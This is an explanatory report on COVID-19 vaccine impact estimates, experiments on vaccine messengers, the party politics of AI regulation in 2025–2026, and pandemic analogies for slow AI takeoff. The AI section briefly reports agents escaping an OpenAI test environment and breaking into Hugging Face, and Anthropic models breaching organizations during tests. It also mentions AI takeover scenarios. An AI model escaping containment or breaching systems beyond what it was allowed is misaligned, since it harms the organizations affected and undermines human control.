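| Steele and colleagues (2022) | United States, December 2020 – September 2021 | 235,000 |
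| Commonwealth Fund (2022) | United States, December 2020 – November 2022 | 3.2 million |
| Watson and colleagues (2022) | World, December 2020 – December 2021 | 14.4 million, or 19.8 million using excess deaths |
| Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) | World, 2020–2024 | 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million |

The last two rows conflict even though the lower estimate covers a longer period. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, and his co-authors used a calculation that in simplified form is:

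deaths prevented = people vaccinated × chance of infection × chance that infection kills × protection from the vaccine

Suppose 50 million older people get vaccinated and 60% of them would catch the virus. If infection would kill 2% of those who catch it and the vaccine prevents 75% of those deaths, it saves 450,000 lives. If those rates are 1% and 50%, it saves 150,000. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed a lower risk of death than most earlier models and weaker protection against Omicron. They also counted only the direct benefit to vaccinated people.

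Watson and colleagues included infections that vaccination prevented in others, which raises the total. But they assumed that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines, although many would probably have taken more precautions as deaths rose. Their estimate is therefore probably too high, while the estimate by Ioannidis and colleagues is probably too low.

The Commonwealth Fund's figure also looks high. Adding 3.2 million prevented deaths to the roughly 1.1 million recorded by then implies that COVID-19 would have killed 1.3% of all Americans without vaccines. The estimate by Steele and colleagues, who worked with the CDC, is more cautious because it covers only ten months and counts only deaths prevented among vaccinated adults.

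None of these figures measures the effect of Warp Speed itself, because vaccines would eventually have arrived without it. But the program would have been worth its cost even if it deserves little of the credit. If only a tenth of the 235,000 lives saved depended on it, its $20 billion cost comes to about $850,000 per life, far below the roughly $10 million at which federal agencies typically value a life when they assess safety rules.

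### From Republican achievement to Republican dispute

In 2020, Republican legislators praised the program far more often than Democrats did. In August 2021, some of Trump's supporters booed him at a rally in Alabama for recommending the vaccines. The program's success was still useful to Trump, but many of his voters had come to oppose vaccine mandates and, increasingly, the vaccines themselves.

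That conflict entered the government when Kennedy became health secretary. In May 2025 his department canceled awards to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. In August it began winding down 22 other mRNA vaccine projects with nearly $500 million in federal funding. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad calls that decision a dangerous reversal of scientific progress. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. The trials and later studies of severe illness contradict that as a general claim, although protection against infection faded.

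The department had meanwhile committed $500 million to vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses. This reversed two of Warp Speed's main choices, because it concentrated the money on one type of vaccine and that type requires growing the virus first. Kennedy nevertheless agreed at a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Trump deserved a Nobel Prize for Operation Warp Speed.

Trump still claims credit for Operation Warp Speed. In July 2026 he called the program a "SPECTACULAR SUCCESS" in a post that *Trump Says COVID Vaccine Was Rousing Success* (lee_the_agent, 2026) reproduces. A day earlier, Republican senator Ron Johnson had called the vaccines the greatest government scandal of his lifetime.

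By late 2026 federal policy on mRNA vaccines was mixed. Despite the canceled projects, the FDA had approved the mRNA vaccine mFlusiva in August. Malone and Malone (2026), in *The Kennedy Exception*, complain that Pfizer's and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccines remain licensed and that the National Institutes of Health still funds mRNA research. They also criticize Kennedy for leaving in place COVID-19 vaccine makers' legal protection from most lawsuits, which lasts until the end of 2029.

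Some of the administration's allies want it to go much further. In September, 168 doctors, activists and public figures demanded that it remove mRNA vaccines from the market. The signatories included the Republican congressman Thomas Massie and Tucker Carlson, who in early 2020 had taken the virus more seriously than Hannity did. Focal Points' *Massive MAHA Coalition Representing 63 Million Followers Sends Open Letter to Trump* reprints their threat to withdraw political support if Trump and Kennedy refuse.

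Operation Warp Speed moved quickly in 2020 because a few officials could commit the money without persuading the public, but a few officials could cancel mRNA projects just as easily in 2025.

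## Which messengers changed minds about vaccines

Party leaders had helped divide Americans over vaccines, so researchers tested whether the same leaders could persuade their supporters to get vaccinated. Trump's recommendation apparently made some of his voters more willing to get vaccinated. But shortly before the 2020 election it made Democrats less willing, and a large trial of its effect on vaccinations was inconclusive. The most convincing evidence that a message changed behavior came from the Czech Republic, where researchers told people how many doctors trusted the vaccines.

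### Why an unexpected messenger might persuade

Party leaders already influence their own supporters. A counter-stereotypical messenger, someone who argues for a position the audience does not expect, may be even more persuasive. Republicans expected Biden to promote vaccines, so they learned little when he did. Praise from Trump was harder to dismiss as Democratic politics, and the surprise might also make people think about his message more carefully.

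Unvaccinated Republicans trusted Trump's advice about the vaccine more than their own doctor's. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, report a survey of this group from August and September 2021. Of those surveyed, 40% had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice, compared with 23% for their own doctor, 11% for the scientific community and 8% for Biden.

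Trump had made little use of that trust. According to *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift*, he and his wife got vaccinated in January 2021 but did not publicize it. In March he told a Fox News interviewer that he would recommend the vaccine, including to "a lot of people that don't want to get it", many of whom had voted for him.

### Trump's recommendation as a YouTube ad

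Larsen and his co-authors turned that interview into a 27-second ad. Viewers could skip it after five seconds, so it opened with a Utah news anchor reporting that Trump was urging all Americans to get vaccinated. Trump's own words followed, then a photograph of his daughter Ivanka getting her injection, and finally the line "Your vaccine is waiting for you."

The researchers chose counties where less than half the population had been vaccinated and randomly selected 1,014 of them to receive the ad in October 2021. They spent just under $100,000 to show it 11.6 million times to 6 million people. Google's software placed it most often on the Fox News channel. The researchers then compared the growth in first doses in these counties with that in similar counties that did not get the ad. For example, if first doses rose by an average of 1,103 per county with the ad and 1,000 without it, the estimated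 effect would be 103 additional first doses per county.

The ad led to an estimated 103 extra vaccinations per county, or about 104,000 in all, at roughly $1 each. If that estimate is right, the ad was far more cost-effective than cash payments in a Swedish trial, which cost $24 per extra vaccination.

But chance could easily have produced a difference this large. The one-tailed P value was 0.097, which means that if the ad had no effect, an increase at least this big would still appear about 10% of the time. A one-tailed test counts only increases, on the assumption that the ad could not have reduced vaccination. The more common two-tailed test also counts decreases, and would give a P value of about 0.19. The corresponding 95% range runs from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more.

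The result also depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. When they measured the percentage of residents vaccinated and treated every county equally, the ad appeared to raise it by 0.57 points. When they gave larger counties more weight, the estimate fell to 0.45 points and was no longer statistically significant, even at the looser 10% level. Larsen and colleagues had planned in advance to use the number of vaccinations as their main measure, so they did not choose it for its favorable result. Still, the weaker weighted estimate is some reason to doubt that the effect is dependable.

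Nearly all of the apparent gain came from counties where Trump had won less than 69.4% of the vote in 2016. The effect there was about 259 vaccinations larger than in the more heavily pro-Trump counties. This fits poorly with the theory, which might predict the largest effect where Trump had the most admirers. One possible explanation is that neighbors in the most conservative places put more pressure on people not to get vaccinated.

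The estimate's size is another reason for caution. It implies that the ad persuaded about one in 58 viewers, although only 12% watched to the end and some had already been vaccinated. The researchers also ran no comparison ad without Trump, so they could not tell whether a different messenger would have worked as well. They calculated that the campaign might have prevented 839 deaths, but this assumes that the estimate is accurate and that everyone who got a first dose completed the course.

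### Endorsements compared with information

Endorsements did worse in the ten survey experiments in *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which included 85,191 respondents between October 2020 and December 2022. The researchers randomly varied whether people read an endorsement, official guidance or facts about the virus and vaccines, then asked about their intentions or opinions. The table shows the main results and marks differences that chance could explain as "unclear".

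| What people read | Date | Who answered | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses the vaccine | October 2020 | All adults | −9.2 |
| Anthony Fauci endorses it | October 2020 | All adults | +5.5 |
| Biden endorses it | April 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −9.7 |
| Obama endorses it | April 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −10.9 |
| The CDC recommends masks only for the unvaccinated | June 2021 | All adults | +6.0 |
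| The CDC recommends masks for everyone | September 2021 | All adults | +1.5 |
| A doctor explains how contagious Delta is | September 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | +1.6 (unclear) |
| Facts about boosters and a winter surge | Late 2022 | Vaccinated adults without a booster | +8.3 |
| The same facts, about a child's booster | Late 2022 | Adults with vaccinated children at home | +16.2 |
| The same facts, about a child's first vaccine | Late 2022 | Adults with unvaccinated children at home | +5.7 (unclear) |

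In October 2020, Democrats were less willing to take a vaccine described as endorsed by Trump, while strong Republicans were more willing. Fauci's endorsement raised willingness, with no clear difference between the parties. When the description named both men, the harm from Trump's endorsement disappeared. In the seven-country experiment two months earlier, experts and bipartisan coalitions had similarly avoided most of the loss of support.

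By April 2021, no endorser clearly helped. The researchers tested endorsers including Trump, Fauci, the basketball player LeBron James and the news anchor Jorge Ramos, and the average effects were negative or indistinguishable from zero. They were surprised that Biden and Obama put off unvaccinated Democrats as well as Republicans. They suggest that the Democrats who were still unvaccinated had weak ties to their party, or suspected something was wrong with a vaccine that needed famous supporters.

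Information and guidance sometimes had no effect, but they did not push the parties apart. Baxter-King and colleagues call this "parallel" persuasion, because Democrats and Republicans start with different opinions and move in the same direction by similar amounts. The evidence for equal movement is strongest for the CDC's mask advice. In two of the five information experiments, the data could not rule out a 10-point difference between the parties' responses.

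Information clearly succeeded only with an easier audience, people who had already accepted a COVID-19 vaccine for themselves or their children and were now considering a booster. Facts about Delta did not noticeably change the minds of people who had refused a first dose. These experiments support using information to avoid a partisan backlash, but they do not show that it could have closed the partisan gap in first vaccinations.

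### Trials with Trump voters and other conservatives

Trump did better with an audience of only his supporters. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele et al., 2021) reports a March 2021 study of 387 Trump voters who were not fully vaccinated. One group watched a minute of Trump's Fox News interview, another watched a video of Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, giving five facts about the vaccine, and a third saw no video.

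Among people shown no video, 35% said they would not get fully vaccinated, compared with 34% of those shown Frieden's facts and 24% of those shown Trump's interview. After adjustment for age, education and other differences, the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers was 85% higher with Trump's video than without one. That result was only just statistically significant, and it fell slightly short of significance when 50 people who had already had one dose were excluded.

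The result contradicted a widely reported focus group in which Republicans had praised Frieden's facts and said Trump would not persuade them. People may not know what will change their minds, or may not want to admit that a politician could. But Robertson and colleagues compared two whole videos, so they could not separate the speaker's effect from the message's. Trump praised the vaccine as his own achievement and told viewers they had their freedoms. This message could have appealed to his voters whoever delivered it.

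Another experiment, from April 2021, was less encouraging. In *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, Reddinger, Levine and Charness (2022) showed unvaccinated Americans messages about the vaccine that ended with a recommendation from a famous person. Among 963 conservatives, Trump's recommendation worked about as well as one from Barack and Michelle Obama or the football player Tom Brady. Fauci's worked less well. Conservatives who saw it had about 46% lower odds of giving a higher rating of their willingness to get vaccinated than those who saw Trump's, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

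Every participant saw some recommendation, so this trial cannot show whether Trump's recommendation helped or just did less harm than Fauci's. The researchers also tailored messages to Black, Latino, religious and conservative respondents and to parents. Black participants, for instance, might read that the vaccine trials had included African Americans. Receiving more of these tailored messages had no detectable effect on willingness.

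### Religious leaders and doctors

A messenger can also share an audience's religion rather than its politics. *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021) studied 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians. All watched Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, answer questions about the vaccines. A randomly chosen group was also told that Collins and many other medical experts were religious, and heard Collins begin by declaring his faith in Jesus.

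On 100-point scales, this raised trust in Collins by 8.4 points but intentions to get vaccinated by only 1.5. The effects were larger among more religious participants. Trusting an expert evidently does not remove most people's other reasons for refusing. A campaign that measured only trust would have greatly overestimated its success.

Clergy may be more persuasive in some places. *Bridging Faith and Health*, a study of Muslim leaders in Norway, describes a survey experiment in South Dakota by Viskupič and Wiltse. Messages from religious leaders had a positive effect, but the researchers detected no effect from messages by political or medical leaders. In the trial by Reddinger and colleagues, however, the evangelical pastor Rick Warren did no better than Trump among religious conservatives, and the Pope did significantly worse than Trump among Catholic conservatives.

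Doctors' success depended on what they asked people to do and when. *Doctors' and Nurses' Social Media Ads Reduced Holiday Travel and COVID-19 Infections* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) found that short videos by doctors and nurses could change behavior before most people had access to a vaccine. During the Omicron wave, much of the same team used the same kind of video in Facebook campaigns for vaccination in the United States and France. *The Impact of Large-Scale Social Media Advertising Campaigns on COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ho, Breza and colleagues) found no effect on first doses in either country.

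That failure was informative because the trials were precise. The American trial ruled out an increase of more than 0.16 percentage points, or 160 people in a population of 100,000. The estimated effect of Trump's ad was 0.57 points, more than three times that limit. The two campaigns differed in messenger, audience and date, so the results could both be right, but the comparison makes the larger estimate harder to accept.

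### What Czech doctors thought

In February 2021, Bartoš and three co-authors surveyed Czech doctors about the COVID-19 vaccines through the country's medical association, which every doctor must join. Of the 9,650 who replied, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. But in a representative sample of 2,101 Czech adults, the most common guess was that only half of doctors trusted the vaccines. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) suggests that news reports may have contributed to this misperception by giving supporters and skeptics equal time.

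On 15 March the researchers showed a random half of the sample three charts of the doctors' answers and showed the other half nothing about the survey. They then questioned both groups repeatedly until the end of November.

Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts were about 3 percentage points more likely to say they intended to get vaccinated. By July, when every adult could get a dose, they were about 4 points more likely to have had one. The difference was still there in November, when 77% of the whole sample had been vaccinated, so the charts did more than speed up vaccinations that would have happened anyway. They reduced the number of people who remained unvaccinated by roughly 13% to 16%.

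The researchers also checked whether people were telling the truth about being vaccinated. A different polling company asked the same people about vaccination, and only two who had reported a dose in the main survey said they hadn't had one. Participants could also provide details from their official vaccination certificates, and those who had seen the charts were no less willing or able to do so than those who hadn't.

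The 4-point rise in vaccination is surprising because the charts raised people's average estimate of doctors' support by only 5 or 6 points, when it had been about 30 points too low. The charts may have strongly affected a minority, or reassured people without changing their estimates much. The participants were also regular survey-takers, who probably paid closer attention than someone scrolling past an ad.

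Other research suggests that the approach has limits. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* also reported encouraging results, from an earlier American experiment, but the sample was small and unrepresentative, and the experiment measured attitudes rather than vaccination. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, based on studies from December 2021, found that people who perceived more scientific agreement supported vaccination more, but found no evidence that the perception caused the support. American Republicans who remained unvaccinated in 2021 had little confidence in scientists, so a similar campaign might have achieved less with them than it did with Czechs that March.

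### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers ran their trials. In October 2020, nobody could get a vaccine outside a clinical trial, and many people had not made up their minds. The Czech researchers reached people in March 2021, when only 9% of their sample had been vaccinated. By that autumn, Americans who were still unvaccinated had turned down free doses for months. This could explain why information about Delta failed in September and doctors' ads failed that winter. It also makes it less likely that Trump's ad that October had a large effect, though his supporters may not have heard him recommend the vaccine before.

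The audience mattered just as much. Suppose a town has 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans, all unvaccinated, and Trump's endorsement persuades 50 Republicans to get vaccinated but dissuades 150 Democrats. Showing it to everyone results in 100 fewer vaccinations. If 900 of the Democrats are already vaccinated, the same rate of backlash loses only 15, for a net gain of 35. A message that was harmful in October 2020 could have become useful a year later, especially on a conservative channel.

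Finally, most of these researchers measured intentions within minutes of showing people a message. Someone who says yes in a survey may never make an appointment, or may have been about to make one anyway. Only the YouTube, Facebook and Czech trials measured vaccination itself. One found a lasting increase, one found no effect and one was inconclusive. The case for Trump's endorsement therefore rests mainly on what his voters said they would do.

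### Choosing a messenger and checking the results

A campaign for the whole public should start early, before refusing becomes a habit or a sign of loyalty. A factual message from doctors is the safest choice, provided a survey first confirms that they agree. Politicians are better suited to private or narrowly targeted appeals to their own supporters. Biden or Obama would have been a poor choice for reaching the unvaccinated in the spring of 2021. By then Fauci was also a poor choice for reaching conservatives, many of whom had lost trust in health officials.

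Planners should also keep a randomly chosen comparison group that does not see the campaign. In *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs*, Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) evaluated about $40 million of vaccine advertising on Facebook and Instagram through 819 randomized experiments. Testing ads while they run is therefore practical on a large scale. Comparing two messengers who read the same script would show whether the messenger made a difference.

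County totals are usually too crude to show whether a message raised vaccinations. In the YouTube trial, the standard error, or typical chance error in the estimate, was about 79 vaccinations per county. An effect generally has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 220 vaccinations per county here, for a two-tailed test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of 103 with the same reliability would take between four and five times as many counties, which is more than the country has. Yet the ad was so cheap that if it added just four vaccinations per county, it would have cost less per vaccination than the Swedish payments. To find out whether such a small effect is real, planners need records of individual vaccinations, with suitable privacy protections, not county totals.

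Views, clicks and a rise in trust cannot show that a campaign is working. If people who saw the message cannot recall its main fact two weeks later, that is an early warning sign. Planners should report results separately for each party's supporters, because a gain in one group can hide a backlash in the other. If vaccinations fall in either group relative to its comparison group, planners should stop showing the message to that group. If after several weeks the data rule out any increase in vaccinations large enough to justify the cost, as they did for first doses in the Facebook trials, planners should spend the money on something other than another ad.

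## Party politics of AI risk in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 about half of Republicans and a somewhat larger share of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate it. President Trump dismissed the danger that September, but some Republicans in Congress were writing safety bills with Democrats, and each party was divided over how strict the rules should be.

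### How concern changed

Pew Research Center has asked people since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the share who were more concerned, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

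| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 |

Between 2023 and June 2026, concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but changed little among moderates in both parties. Committed partisans tend to follow politics closely, so they may have been reacting to their leaders, but the survey did not test that. Trump's return to office with the support of several technology executives may also have changed how each side saw the industry.

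Someone who worries about AI in daily life may be thinking of jobs or privacy rather than a catastrophe. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about specific dangers. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

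### Support for rules and trust in the enforcers

People can fear AI without wanting a particular law, or want a law without trusting the government to enforce it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the same respondents' views on both harm and regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll on the pace of development.

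| What people said | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country over ten years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI is bad for society | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
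| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The parties differed more over regulation than over the harm they expected. But most Republicans who did not want more regulation thought the current amount was about right, and only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said the government had done too much. In the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

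Opposition to data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, grew in both parties. Between the Annenberg surveys of February–March and June–July, it rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

Trust in the government to regulate AI partly followed which party held the White House. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in March 2025, compared with 44% of all adults. A CBS News poll in May 2026 found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. Many Democrats therefore wanted stronger rules but did not expect the government to apply them well.

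Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to handle it. Poll results depend partly on the answers offered. In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* put Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, with 97% of voters picking one party or the other and 84% of Republicans choosing their own. People evidently tend to side with their own party when they have to choose, even if they have little confidence in the choice.

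### The fight over state laws

With no broad federal law on AI, states wrote their own, and much of the technology industry asked Congress to override them (preemption). Republican leaders put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The vote overstates how much senators agreed, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, 17 Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop it.

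Republican lawmakers circulated similar language that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

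Democrats were also divided. Colorado's Democratic governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original law. Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad new law despite an industry request for a veto. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, avoided taking a position on preemption, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

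The leading House safety bill combined new federal duties for developers with limits on state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have preempted some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the largest models to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposed the three-year preemption, saying at a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)).

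Voters were less divided by party than politicians in Washington over who should write AI rules. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead, and 15% of each party preferred the states. Many of the rest were unsure. Voters who opposed blocking state laws may therefore have wanted some rules, whoever wrote them.

### Responses to the incidents of 2026

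In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that month that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for a way to control the pace of AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk backed him.

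Trump answered on 14 September, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and saying the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president (Los Angeles Times, *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, 2026). He also tied the warnings to older partisan disputes. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him comparing them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* notes a comparison with climate change. He was milder in a phone call to a conference the same day, saying that "we have to be a little bit careful" but that he would not stop an industry (CBN, *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*).

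Not all Republicans followed him. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the posts and rejected a moratorium, arguing that it would let China overtake the United States, although he wanted to make sure the models were safe. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had joined the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in seeking limits on AI's greatest dangers.

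David Sacks, a Trump adviser, made a more specific objection than the president. He said companies that feared their own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and accused them of wanting a cartel and protection from lawsuits. That is a reasonable warning about motives, but it does not address Altman's main request, for help with international coordination, which no company can arrange alone.

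Leading Democrats had begun to claim the issue before Trump's posts. Barack Obama said at a fundraiser on 10 September that AI should move to the center of the party's agenda. The next day Hillary Clinton said the danger was too great for partisanship and called for an AI commission "on warp speed". She praised the vaccine program as the one good thing Trump did in his first term.

Trump then acted on part of what the company heads had asked for, while still rejecting measures to slow AI down. On 25 September, after he met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, which Beijing called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that provided for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary,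 and courts cannot enforce it.

It is unclear whether Trump's words changed Republican voters' views. The latest Pew and Annenberg surveys came before his September posts, and the October polls used different questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

### Campaign money and the November elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei help fund, wanted stricter oversight. Each network supported candidates from both parties. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts their spending at more than $54 million and $63 million, respectively.

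Their most expensive fight was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, but the victory weakened Leading the Future's donor support. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October.

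The networks then grew more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how they changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Two committees that supported the industry spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. In Florida, Leading the Future spent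 over $2 million on ads for the Republican Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Many had campaigned against the AI industry, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) presents the results as a warning to politicians who side with the industry. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters can call an issue important and still vote as they would have anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area, yet predominantly voted Republican. The AP Voter Poll suggests a broader cause, since it found that most voters were exhausted and exasperated by Trump (PBS News, *How Trump and Republicans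 lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

### Congress in November and December

Cooperation continued after the election. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by two Democrats and a Texas Republican (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip exports to China to the annual defense bill. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes several cross-party bills, including one that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had proposed to let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible.

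The FRONTIER Act was becoming less bipartisan. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency existed, while Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, stressed innovation and competitiveness. Some incoming committee leaders wanted to protect their own authority and were lobbying against a special House panel on AI.

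The new Congress meets in January 2027 with 56 Democratic senators out of 100. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support an AI law, and Trump could still veto it.

### Comparison with early 2020

By late 2026, AI risk showed some signs of becoming a partisan marker. As in February 2020, the president was playing down a danger that leading Democrats stressed, and he had linked it to disputes on which his supporters already had a side. The partisan gap over whether AI was moving too fast was about 25 points, slightly wider than the gap in avoiding small gatherings in mid-March 2020. But Republican leaders were openly divided, many voters trusted neither party, and majorities in both parties wanted more regulation. AI also had no visible, everyday equivalent of the mask. The closest was opposing a local data center, which most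 Republicans did too. Such agreement can be brief, as it was in 2020, when broad support for closures lasted only about six weeks.

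## How far the pandemic resembles an AI threat

People who worry about AI began comparing it with COVID-19 within months of the first lockdowns. Most drew gloomy conclusions, because governments had responded late to a familiar kind of danger and AI was an unfamiliar one. The comparison is useful for judging how institutions treat warnings. It is less useful for judging who would have to cooperate, since restraining AI might require a few companies and governments to act rather than the whole public. The pandemic also had no equivalent of an AI system that could set people against each other on purpose.

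### Krakovna's comparison

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic with a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over years rather than suddenly. She used a definition from the researcher Paul Christiano, under which world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. A slow takeoff should give people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. She argued that COVID-19 had offered the same opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them.

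Governments had experience of SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, yet most failed to stockpile protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. Krakovna expected AI to follow the same course, with people who urged early action looking panicky and those who dismissed the danger looking prudent. After Omicron she was slightly more hopeful, because governments had generally reacted faster to it than to the original virus. She thought small AI disasters might give them similar practice.

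Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, replied that most institutions had acted on COVID-19 within about two months, while a slow takeoff would give them years. He added that developers could prevent a dangerous AI system from being released, whereas nobody can stop every new virus from emerging. He also argued that the pandemic had brought many new problems, but partly withdrew this point when another reader listed failures on problems that experts already understood.

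Another critic thought a pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus appeared without warning, while the growing effects of AI would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna doubted that obvious effects would produce agreement about the danger, since someone with a helpful robot at home might decide that warnings about AI taking over were exaggerated.

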